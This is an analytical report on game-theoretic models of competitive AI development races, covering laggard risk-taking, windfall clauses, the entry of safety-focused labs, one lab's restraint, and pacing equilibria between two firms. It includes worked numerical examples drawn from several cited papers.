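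Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity between states to existing rivalry and to the size of the advantage that the technology gives its owner. They suggest that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Between companies, existing rivalry may be a weaker source of enmity, but the size of the advantage is probably a stronger one if the winner takes most of the market.

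### When the laggard gambles

The follower in the 2013 model has no time to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower time by modelling a race between two states that lasts many rounds. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may move up a level after each round. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deployment is perfectly safe at the highest level of knowledge, so a state can gain something by waiting.

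As a simplified case, suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, and deploying now carries a 10 percent chance of disaster. Its payoff falls by e, its enmity, if it loses and by 1 if there is a disaster. Deploying is better than waiting if the chance of winning times e is greater than the chance of disaster times 1 − e. The chance of winning must therefore exceed 40 percent when enmity is 0.2, but only 2.5 percent when it is 0.8.

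In the full model, the laggard deploys early when enmity is high and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise it holds back unless it catches up. This can reverse the 2013 result that a wider lead is safer. A laggard that fails to catch up may take a large risk that it would have avoided if it had drawn level, because drawing level would have let it get the same performance more safely. Even a leader that fears disaster may respond by deploying sooner, partly to end the race before the laggard causes one.

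Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In one of their numerical examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start deploying versions they had been holding back. The effect disappears once the technology is so safe that they would deploy it anyway, which happens sooner when enmity is high. A lab that shares its safety research widely might do harm before that point and good after it.

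Experimental evidence on laggards is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The preregistered predictions failed. People took as many risks at 60 percent as at 90, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, which fits the idea that safety levels are complements. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this effect was barely significant in one specification and not significant in another. Unsafe moves in the experiment endangered only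 the player who made them, whereas an unsafe AI lab might also endanger its rivals.

### Sharing the winner's gains

If enmity causes the danger, labs could try to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms sign a Windfall Clause, a promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Their main concern was fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the promise to the 2013 race model and found that it also makes the labs safer.

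Let t be the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and d be how badly a lab rates the donation compared with keeping the money, on the same scale as enmity. If all labs sign, they behave as though their enmity were

e × (1 − t) / (1 − td).

In the race with a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 and a safety level of 0.2, suppose d is 0.5. If the leader pledges 89 percent of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.2 and the leader becomes completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.56 even though it gives most of the prize away, because it no longer has an 80 percent chance of destroying the prize. The follower's payoff rises from 0 to 0.44. Bova and colleagues show that whenever the leader gains from some pledge, it does best with the smallest pledge that brings complete safety.

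Firms could also sign before they know who is ahead. In one example with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and m = 2, both would agree to give away the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety.

These results depend on every competitor signing, and Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only once all have signed. But a safety-motivated lab might have to pledge alone. If only the leader in the example pledged 89 percent, the follower's enmity would fall from 1 to 0.56, because it would like some of what the leader did with the money. The leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.36, and its expected payoff would stay at 0.2. (This one-sided case is worked out here and is not in their paper.) So a lone pledge could help a little, provided the follower believes it. Convincing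 the follower may be hard, because a company that had won such a race might be powerful enough to escape the courts.

### What a single choice leaves out

The 2013 model is static. All labs choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and the lab with the highest score wins. More safety lowers a lab's score, so a safer lab is slower in that sense, but the score only ranks the labs and doesn't determine when the winner finishes. The model also omits the users who would have benefited from an earlier system.

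The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the race ends with the first success. Roussel and colleagues, whose own model makes the same assumption, point out that a loser might go on to build its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, the labs generally become less safe, because caution still slows a lab down in the race while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

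A lab in a one-shot race also cannot slow down, watch what its rivals do and then speed up again. It cannot reward restraint or punish recklessness, though people in the experiment did respond to their opponents' last move. Gan lists several newer models, including one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared danger and choose how fast to advance. In that model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

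Finally, the model fixes the number of labs, n, in advance. Starting a new lab out of worry about the race changes n and the average enmity, and the formula for the blind race, m / (en), depends on both.

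## Adding a safety-motivated lab to the race

People who worry about the race might found a lab, hoping to win more safely than anyone else would. In the blind race above, with m = 1 and every lab's enmity at 1, adding a third lab with the same aims lowers everyone's safety from one half to one third. The founders would have to be careful enough to make up for that drop. Newcomers in the 2013 model also have their capability without having to acquire researchers or computers. A real entrant needs both, and the effect of its entry depends partly on where it gets them.

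### Splitting a fixed pool

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom" when it arrives. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

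A small example with the same elements shows why, using simple formulas and numbers chosen for this report, not taken from the paper. Suppose n equal labs share a pool of resources. If a fraction a of the pool goes into speed, AGI takes 1/a years on average. The winning lab causes a disaster with probability a, the fraction of its own resources that it put into speed rather than safety. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, while a disaster gives every lab −0.5. Labs discount the future at 5 percent a year.

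Each lab then chooses a so that

1 − 3a = U,

where U is what the lab expects from the race as it stands. The left side is the gain from a little more speed: the lab comes first more often, but its wins are less safe. The right side is what the lab gives up by winning, because a win ends the race and everything the lab could have hoped for by waiting. When all labs choose the same a,

U = [(1 − a)/n − 0.5a] × a/(a + 0.05).

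The bracket is the value of AGI to a lab that doesn't yet know who will win, and the last factor discounts that value for the wait. With more labs, each is less likely to win, so U falls, waiting becomes less attractive, and a rises.

| Labs sharing the pool | Share on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected years to AGI | Value of AGI to each lab (the bracket) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7.2 | 0.79 |
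| 2 | 27% | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 31% | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 33% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 35% | 2.8 | −0.07 |

With more than four labs, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI. They still race, because a lab that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's disaster and would lose its chance of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size of this kind in their model. In an article from their school, UChicago Harris (2026), they offer this result as an explanation for why AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

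Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the risk of doom falls when there are fewer labs than the critical size and rises when there are more. In the example, doubling every lab's resources cuts the risk from 13.9 to 10.6 percent for a lone lab and from 26.8 to 26.0 percent for two. It changes nothing for four labs, and for six it raises the risk slightly, from 35.3 to 35.5 percent. More resources bring the outcome closer, which makes U larger if AGI is worth having and more negative if it isn't. Labs with something good to look forward to become more careful. Dziuda's policy suggestion in the Harris article, to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, follows the same reasoning.

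### When each lab brings its own compute

An entrant with new money can add computers without taking any from other labs. Gan models this case, in which every lab has its own compute and keeps it when others enter. The labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a research share, the fraction of its compute it uses to make models more capable.

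| Labs | Research share | Months to the finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce the row for three labs, so only the other rows are results. Each lab always uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, which limits research to 95 percent. Adding a fifth lab makes no difference only because the first four have already reached that limit.

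A lab in this model accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The danger is measured as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole race. The required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The requirement is 0.050 for two labs, 0.083 for three and 0.106 for four. One reason it rises is that a lab counts only its own share of the danger it causes, and that share shrinks as labs are added. The other is that each new lab is one more rival from which a head start can take the prize.

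These figures assume that the industry's danger depends on how hard labs race, not on how many there are. Each of N labs contributes 1/N of that danger, so a new lab that changed nobody's research share would add none. This assumption isolates the effect of competition but makes entry look safer. Gan also considers the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed hazard at a given research share. Each lab then takes into account the same fraction of the danger it creates, however many rivals it has, and the required reduction peaks at three labs. Gan's formula and parameters give a required reduction of 0.075 for two labs, 0.083 for three, 0.080 for four and 0.075 for five.

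Labs therefore choose the same research share whether there are two or five of them, and Gan's other calculations put that share between 25 and 50 percent. By this report's calculations, the risk is still far higher with five labs (83 to 90 percent) than with two (51 to 60 percent), because a catastrophe can start in more places. Gan finds that total risk rises with each added lab up to five, but does not prove that it always does.

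### A case where more labs are safer

The opposite result is also possible. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which came a year before the joint paper, models labs that each decide how tightly to restrict their own systems. Looser restrictions make a system stronger, but if any lab loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the least restricted system.

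Polborn's model is one of the few that can include a careful lab, since it lets labs value winning differently, but the difference turns out not to matter. A lab that is stricter than its loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until the two match. The most reckless lab alone determines how much risk everyone takes. Only a lab that places no value on winning would be willing to stay stricter.

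Adding a lab makes this race slightly safer. Suppose the most reckless lab would accept one percentage point of catastrophe risk for a ten-point increase in its chance of winning, and a system 10 percent stronger than its only rival has 1.33 to 1 odds of winning. The risk of catastrophe is then 6.7 percent with two labs and 6.1 percent with three. With more rivals, a small increase in strength is less likely to change who wins, while a catastrophe would be just as bad for the lab. An entrant as reckless as the incumbents would have the same effect as a cautious one.

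Polborn's formula overstates the benefit when there are many labs. If strength is much more decisive, the formula gives a risk of 42 percent with two labs and 21 percent with ten. But it only ensures that no lab would gain from a small change in strength, and one of the ten labs would gain by making its system about 10 percent stronger at once. Applying Polborn's full equilibrium condition raises the figure for ten labs to about 34 percent.

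This model does not include time, and its restrictions have no downside. In the pool example, extra speed raises a lab's chance of finishing next month by the same amount however many rivals it has. That seems closer to a race for a first breakthrough, whereas Polborn's contest is closer to a market in which several finished systems compete for customers.

### How careful the entrant would have to be

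The private labs in Gan's paper and in the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues all have the same objective, so we can't answer the founders' question directly from either paper. Extending the pool example gives a rough answer. In the extended example, two ordinary labs are joined by a third that counts a disaster as a loss of 10 instead of 0.5. The third lab either draws its resources equally from the other two, leaving each lab with a third of the pool, or brings new resources equal to what each incumbent already has.

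| Entrant | Incumbents' share on speed | Entrant's share on speed | Expected years to AGI | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | – | 3.7 | 26.8% |
| Ordinary, from the pool | 31.2% | 31.2% | 3.2 | 31.2% |
| Careful, from the pool | 29.0% | 13.7% | 4.2 | 26.1% |
| Ordinary, new resources | 31.1% | 31.1% | 2.1 | 31.1% |
| Careful, new resources | 28.8% | 14.2% | 2.8 | 25.9% |

The careful entrant slightly more than offsets the harm of its own entry. To break even, it has to weigh disaster about seven times as heavily as the incumbents do. The source of its resources hardly affects the risk but greatly affects the timing. An entrant that draws on the pool delays AGI by about five months, while one with new resources brings it forward by almost a year. An earlier date isn't dangerous in itself in this example, but it is in Gan's model, because safety knowledge there accumulates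 month by month.

More caution by the entrant wouldn't reduce the risk much. An entrant with new resources and unlimited concern about disaster would still put 11 percent into speed, because winning would keep a more dangerous rival from winning. The risk would then be 25.5 percent. No choice of speed would bring the risk below about 25.4 percent, because a much slower lab rarely wins.

The incumbents also become less careful when the careful lab arrives, because each is less likely to win. The effect reverses in a crowded market, where labs already expect AGI to leave them worse off. With eight incumbents, a new lab makes the others more careful if it puts less than 18 percent of its resources into speed. The chance that it wins safely then makes the race less bad for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments,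 and the Harris article adds that it could encourage private firms to be more careful.

Unlike a public project, a private lab has to satisfy investors, and none of these models includes a reason for it to keep its founders' objective as it grows. In the example, a careful entrant with new resources lowers the risk by 0.9 percentage points, while one that ends up like its rivals raises it by 4.3. A one-in-five chance of ending up like them is enough to cancel the expected benefit. The numbers are invented, but the gap between the two outcomes gives founders reason to worry about how they will bind their successors to the original objective.

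### When the careful people were already inside

Real entrants fall between the two cases in the table. Investors may provide money that no existing lab would have received, but if chipmakers can't expand production quickly, that money buys computers that other labs wanted. Experienced researchers are even scarcer. Anthropic drew at least part of its staff from the existing pool of researchers, since its founders came from OpenAI.

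A split can also change the lab that the founders leave. The table assumes that the incumbents' aims stay the same. Suppose instead that the careful people already work at one of the two original labs and their influence makes it count a disaster as a loss of 2, while the other lab still counts it as 0.5. The risk of disaster is then 21.7 percent.

Now the careful people leave with half of their lab's resources. Their new lab counts a disaster as a loss of 10, and the old lab goes back to counting it as a loss of 0.5. The risk rises to 25.7 percent, even though the two labs weigh disaster more heavily on average than the undivided lab did. The undivided lab was already cautious, so the new lab's extra concern makes it only a little more careful, while the old lab becomes much less careful. The split also adds a competitor. If the careful people had no influence at the old lab, the split would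 lower the risk slightly, as in the table. The case for leaving therefore depends heavily on how much influence they had there.

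## Three labs and a shared hazard: what one lab's restraint achieves

A careful lab could slow down instead of trying to win the race. One experiment with Gan's model, used above, can help estimate how much safer this makes everyone. It holds one of three labs to a slower pace and lets the other two respond.

### The race and its dangers

As before, each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on research and spends 5 percent on safety. The rest serves customers. Each lab keeps the same research share for the whole race.

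At a research share of 50 percent, the race takes 18 months. Halving the share adds only about four months, because half the research compute still gives 71 percent of the pace. Compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches the later stages.

Some of the danger comes from using a system of a given capability, and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and builds up with each gain in capability. The knowledge gained from safety research reduces both kinds. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. Delay therefore adds months of exposure but also gives the labs more knowledge at each stage, and in Gan's baseline the knowledge matters more. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and even a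 lab that cared only about safety would have no reason to slow down.

When all three labs put half their compute into research, the probability of catastrophe over the race is 75 percent. Each lab's research accounts for a third of the cumulative hazard, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a base stake, and one also wins a prize worth three times that stake. Arriving a month before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by 1.08, and a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. Labs discount the future at 3 percent a year.

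### What a month of delay costs a lab

If the three labs are level, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize and so stands to lose two base stakes on average. A lab that arrives a month later loses 0.25 percent of that amount to discounting. Its chance of the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which takes away another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

In return, the lab is more likely to survive. Each cut of 0.01 in cumulative hazard raises its chance of survival by about 1 percent of its previous value. But a month's delay by one lab cuts the hazard by only a third as much as a month's delay by all three. The lab therefore waits only if the cut from a delay by all three would be at least three times 2.75 percent, or 8.3 percent.

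Changing the labs' aims lowers this requirement. If a lab counted its rivals' losses as its own, it would wait a month for a cut of 2.75 percent, because the delay would protect three stakes instead of one. If it counted only its own losses but speed did not improve its chance of the prize, it would lose only 0.25 percent by waiting a month, and would do so for a cut of 0.75 percent. With both changes, the requirement is 0.25 percent. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profit has the same requirement, because it counts every lab's losses and no lab falls behind when all of them wait.

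| What all three labs take into account | Hazard cut required for a month's delay | Research share | Length of race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own losses and the prize | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab's losses and the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Own losses only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every lab's losses, no prize for speed | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

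(The 37 months come from putting Gan's 3.1 percent into the model's formula for arrival dates.)

The first two rows show the effect of the hazard externality, the danger to others that a lab doesn't count. Here it is two thirds of the commercial harm from a lab's speed. If every lab counted that harm, risk would fall by 42 percentage points even with the prize on offer.

The prize and the externality multiply each other's effect on risk, so the 63-point drop from removing the prize (third row) does not by itself show that the prize matters more. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to any private reason to hurry, and the prize is the largest such reason. Removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if the externality is removed first.

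Gan finds one other way to reach the outcome in the last row. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up both progress and danger for everyone. Each lab would then weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience. This case is idealized, because real releases are delayed, omit some research and also reach foreign rivals.

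### One lab slows down

In Gan's main experiment on restraint, one lab adopts a lower research share and the other two choose their best responses.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three labs adopted the lower share | Portion of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
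| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the last row, the restrained lab has almost stopped. Its rivals slow down too, but only to 35 percent, and they finish after about 20 months. Risk falls by 18 percentage points, compared with 69 if all three labs had slowed as much as the restrained lab.

The rivals' slowdown accounts for only about four of those 18 points. If they had stayed at 50 percent, risk would still have fallen to 61 percent, because nearly a third of the hazard would have gone.

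One lab's restraint achieves about two fifths of the common rule's reduction in cumulative hazard. It achieves only 27 percent of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, because the other two labs are still likely to cause one.

The common rule is also a demanding standard, since it lengthens the race to almost six years. Gan calculates that the best common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months would leave a 47 percent risk. One lab's near-total stop achieves about 64 percent of that rule's benefit.

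Restraint cuts the lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 1 percent. By Gan's payoff formula, its expected value falls by only about a fifth, because everyone is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because it is more likely both to survive and to win. The rivals get most of the benefit, so they have good reason to encourage a careful lab to slow down but little reason to slow down themselves. In the market for ordinary goods at the start, by contrast, the profit-maximising rival bore most of the cost of its competitor's good intentions.

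### Why the rivals don't fill the gap

In the output market, the rival added a third of a unit for every unit the concerned firm cut. The table above shows no such offset, because a lab that slows down leaves its rivals a chance of winning rather than unserved customers.

When one lab drops out of contention, each of the other two has almost an even chance of the prize. Their contest is closer, so a month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points instead of 1.7. But they also have more to lose, on average 2.5 base stakes instead of 2. The second effect is stronger, so the hazard cut needed to persuade a rival to wait falls from 8.3 to 7.5 percent.

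For a small cut by one of N level labs, Gan finds that the rivals slow down if the prize divided by the base stake is more than

N(N − 2),

and speed up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is 3, exactly the baseline value, so the two effects cancel and a slight cut gets no response. The threshold rises to 8 with four labs and 15 with five.

The same payoffs give a lower threshold for a lab that withdraws completely, N² − 3N + 1, which is 1 with three labs, 5 with four and 11 with five. So with more labs, one lab's restraint is more likely to give the others a reason to hurry. A larger prize makes this less likely, because a lab with a good chance at a very large prize has a lot to lose in a catastrophe.

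Displacement is therefore possible in an AI race, but it isn't automatic. In Gan's baseline, one lab's restraint achieves so little because its rivals were already responsible for two thirds of the hazard and keep going, not because of displacement.

### Letting the careful lab choose

Gan treats the restrained lab's pace as given instead of letting the lab choose it. A mixed oligopoly requires a lab that chooses its own pace and has a different objective from its rivals, and none of Gan's cases includes one. Such a case could be added by giving one lab the objective introduced earlier, its own profit minus L × P.

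Suppose one lab counts an extra loss L from a catastrophe, on top of losing its own stake. Its two rivals maximise profit as before, and all three choose their research shares at the same time. The results below come from solving Gan's equations with this extra term and are not Gan's own. L is in multiples of what a lab has at stake when all three are level.

| Extra loss L | Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe |
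|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 45% | 67% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 35% | 57% |

Even a small amount of concern slows the lab greatly. It almost stops at L = 2, where it counts only the commercial losses of its two rivals and none of the public's. When all three labs had the same concern, they settled at 3.1 percent, because they stayed level and each month still affected who won. A lab that slows down alone soon has little chance of winning, so it has little reason to hurry.

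More concern than that would barely reduce the risk. A lab that also counted the lives at risk would have a far larger L, but risk can't fall below about 56 percent while the other two labs race. The lab's values almost completely determine its own pace but only slightly affect the industry's risk.

The model probably exaggerates how readily a careful lab would choose to fall behind. In the model, a lab that falls years behind keeps its base stake, and its compute still doubles every six months. A real company that put 0.1 percent of its compute into research would have trouble keeping its investors, so it would either need much stronger convictions to show the same restraint or restrain itself much less.

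### A slow lab compared with no lab

A lab that has almost stopped is nearly the same as a lab that doesn't exist, so we can compare the 57 percent risk with the risk in a race between two labs, which is 53 percent in Gan's baseline. This suggests that the careful lab would do more good by closing.

The difference comes from the baseline assumption that the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of labs. When three labs race and one nearly stops, each of the others still accounts for a third of the total, whereas each lab in a two-lab race accounts for half. A lab in a two-lab race therefore faces more danger from its own speed, so it is willing to wait if waiting cuts the hazard by 5 percent a month, rather than 7.5, and its research share falls to 11 percent instead of 35.

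If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the two-lab race has the same 7.5 percent requirement. Under Gan's equations, each lab then puts about 34 percent of its compute into research and the risk is about 55 percent, almost the same as when there is a third lab that has nearly stopped.

Once a lab exists and is racing, slowing down removes most of the danger that its presence added. This is a good reason for an existing lab to slow down, but not a reason to found a new lab that plans to do the same.

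### Spending more on safety at the same speed

Restraint can also mean developing more safely at the same pace. Gan tests this by raising the safety share of all three labs, taking the extra compute from customers. When the safety share is 10 percent, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 59 percent, and risk is 67.5 percent. When it is 25 percent, they put all their remaining compute, 75 percent, into research, and risk is 53.6 percent.

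The labs speed up because safer development makes a month of delay less valuable. If they had kept their research share at 50 percent while spending 25 percent on safety, the same equations would give a risk of about 46 percent, so speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, risk would be 4.1 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

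A single lab that spends more on safety avoids part of this problem. Its rivals respond to when it will arrive, which doesn't change if the lab takes the extra compute from serving customers. Suppose one lab raises its safety share fivefold, to 25 percent, and keeps its research share at 50 percent. It learns only 1.6 times as much about safety, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. Risk still falls from 75 to about 68 percent, as much as if the lab had cut its research share to 10 percent, and the lab keeps its place in the race.

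The gain is larger if rivals can use what the lab learns. In the same equations, if all of its safety findings reached them immediately, risk would fall to about 53 percent, even though the rivals would raise their research share to nearly 90 percent. A lab that shares its safety research could therefore reduce risk slightly more than one that almost stops. This result depends heavily on how productive safety research is and on whether rivals apply the findings.

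Extra safety work can reduce the services customers receive, and the race model gives that loss no weight. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds customers to the same model of AI progress, but with a single regulated lab and no rivals who respond. Raising that lab's safety share from 5 to about 15 percent by cutting services to customers lowers risk from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any advance. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the race. Doing most of the extra safety work early lowers risk to about 51 percent for the same loss of services, because early knowledge protects every later stage and customers value early compute less.

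### How far the numbers can be trusted

Most of the important inputs come from one worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group. The example has three companies, an 18-month race, a 75 percent risk at full speed, and a 40 percent risk if the government capped each company's risk. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan interprets the 40 percent figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how fast safety knowledge grows. This interpretation makes safety research, and therefore delay, quite productive.

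Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share. Gan takes the labs' pace as given and uses the model to work out how strongly an early arrival must affect the prize to explain it, so the model doesn't predict that labs race this hard. The share is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Anthropic's share may be higher. According to Gan, its financial statements imply that no more than 38 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and no more than 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The remainder includes free users and internal use as well as research.

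The level of risk matters more. Gan repeats the analysis with a full-speed risk of 25 percent. A racing lab then waits for a hazard cut of 1.7 percent a month instead of 8.3 percent, and the common rule lowers risk to 3.8 percent. The prize explains 44 percent of the gap between the two, averaged over the two orders of removal, compared with 65 percent in the baseline.

Gan doesn't report what one lab's restraint would achieve in this case. If its rivals didn't respond, near-total restraint would lower risk from 25 to about 18.5 percent, a reduction equal to 31 percent of the common rule's benefit, compared with 20 percent in the baseline. One lab's restraint achieves a larger share of the possible benefit when the danger is smaller because the other labs are less likely to cause a catastrophe.

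The explanation fails if the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because impatience and the externality alone would then push labs past a 50 percent research share, even with no prize. A risk that low is plausible, since Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The explanation fails in a similar way if the full-speed race takes less than about 13 months, and published median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months.

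The common rule maximises the labs' joint profit rather than social welfare. It therefore leaves out the users who would wait an extra four years for better systems and everyone outside the industry whom a catastrophe would harm. It would favour a faster pace if it counted the users and a slower one if it counted the outsiders.

The rule also doesn't bind anyone abroad. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a foreign rival six months behind the leading country and calculates that the rival would catch up in 12 months if the leader halted. In that model, some domestic rules make the leading country's own development safer but raise the risk for the world, because they slow the leader late in the race, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A 69-month race under a purely domestic rule would give the rival ample time to overtake the leader.

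Finally, no lab can change its pace during the race. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which at full speed takes only the last three months. A careful lab would want to keep up until then and slow down for the second half. The AI Futures Project similarly points out that rules fixing the share of compute for research add most of their extra time at low levels of capability. A lab with a constant share also can't offer to slow down if its rivals do, or speed up again if they don't.

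## Two labs that watch each other: when a pause is answered with a pause

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change pace in response to each other, unlike the labs in Gan's race. They ask when such firms would hold back for the sake of their own profits, without a government forcing them to.

### Speed, safety and danger

Each lab chooses a development speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (the fastest it can go), and can change it at any moment. A lab's capability is the total of its past development, so it can be measured in years of full-speed work. Safety, which covers both alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The level of safety at any moment determines the safety threshold, the highest capability that is still safe.

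There is no danger while the more capable lab is at or below the threshold. Once it goes past, a catastrophe can happen at any time and would permanently end both labs' profits. The hazard may jump at the threshold, and it never falls as the lab moves further past it. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a system already past the threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

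Before any catastrophe, a lab earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β. A lab's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both advance together at full speed, each lab's profit grows at rate α − β. Development costs nothing in this model, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

The example below uses invented numbers. α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, so joint growth at full speed is worth 0.04 a year. Safety advances at half the maximum speed, labs discount the future at 10 percent a year, and the hazard is the same at any distance past the threshold.

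### Racing and pacing

A lab that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, labs that are level with each other and below the threshold race up to it, then advance at speed g, which keeps them exactly on it. If they are level and past the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far past it that waiting loses more than it gains. In the example, with a hazard of 3 percent a year, that limit is about 1.3 years of full-speed work, and labs beyond it race forever.

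When one lab is behind, it races until it catches up, while the leader decides how far to go before it waits. If the leader pauses, the follower slows down only once the two are level, so the leader has to give up its lead to get a joint slowdown.

Suppose two level labs are on the threshold. If they pace for ever, they face no danger and their profits grow by 2 percent a year. If they race, profits grow by 4 percent a year but a catastrophe may end them. With discount rate r, the two options are worth

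pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

in years of current profit. Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard, which may rise along the way. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

In the example, the right side is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, a hazard of 2 percent a year. At that level, both options are worth 12.5 years of profit. Below it, joint pacing can't last, because either lab would do better by racing forever, no matter how the other responded.

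A leader whose follower never stops racing has a higher cutoff. The follower's progress hurts the leader equally whether or not the leader slows down, so slowing to the speed of safety reduces the leader's growth by (1 − g)α, or 5 percent a year. Slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than that. The theorem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* combines the two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are in equilibrium |
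|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 2% a year | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 2% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 5% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle row, two labs on the threshold would both prefer to pace, but each holds back only if it expects the other to. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the leader is on the threshold and the follower is slightly behind. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows down until the follower draws level and the follower then keeps racing. By the same formulas, the payoff would be about 0.370 if the follower joined in the slower pace. Slowing down therefore lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent if the follower keeps racing and raises it by 7 percent if the follower slows down too. On those figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more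 than a 17 percent chance that the follower will do the same.

A blunter strategy also works in the middle row. Each lab paces until either one races, and from then on it always races.

Faster progress on safety favours pacing. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the maximum speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, because labs that kept to the threshold would give up less growth. But in Gan's race, more spending on safety made the labs speed up. The results differ because Gan's labs can't tie their pace to the progress of safety.

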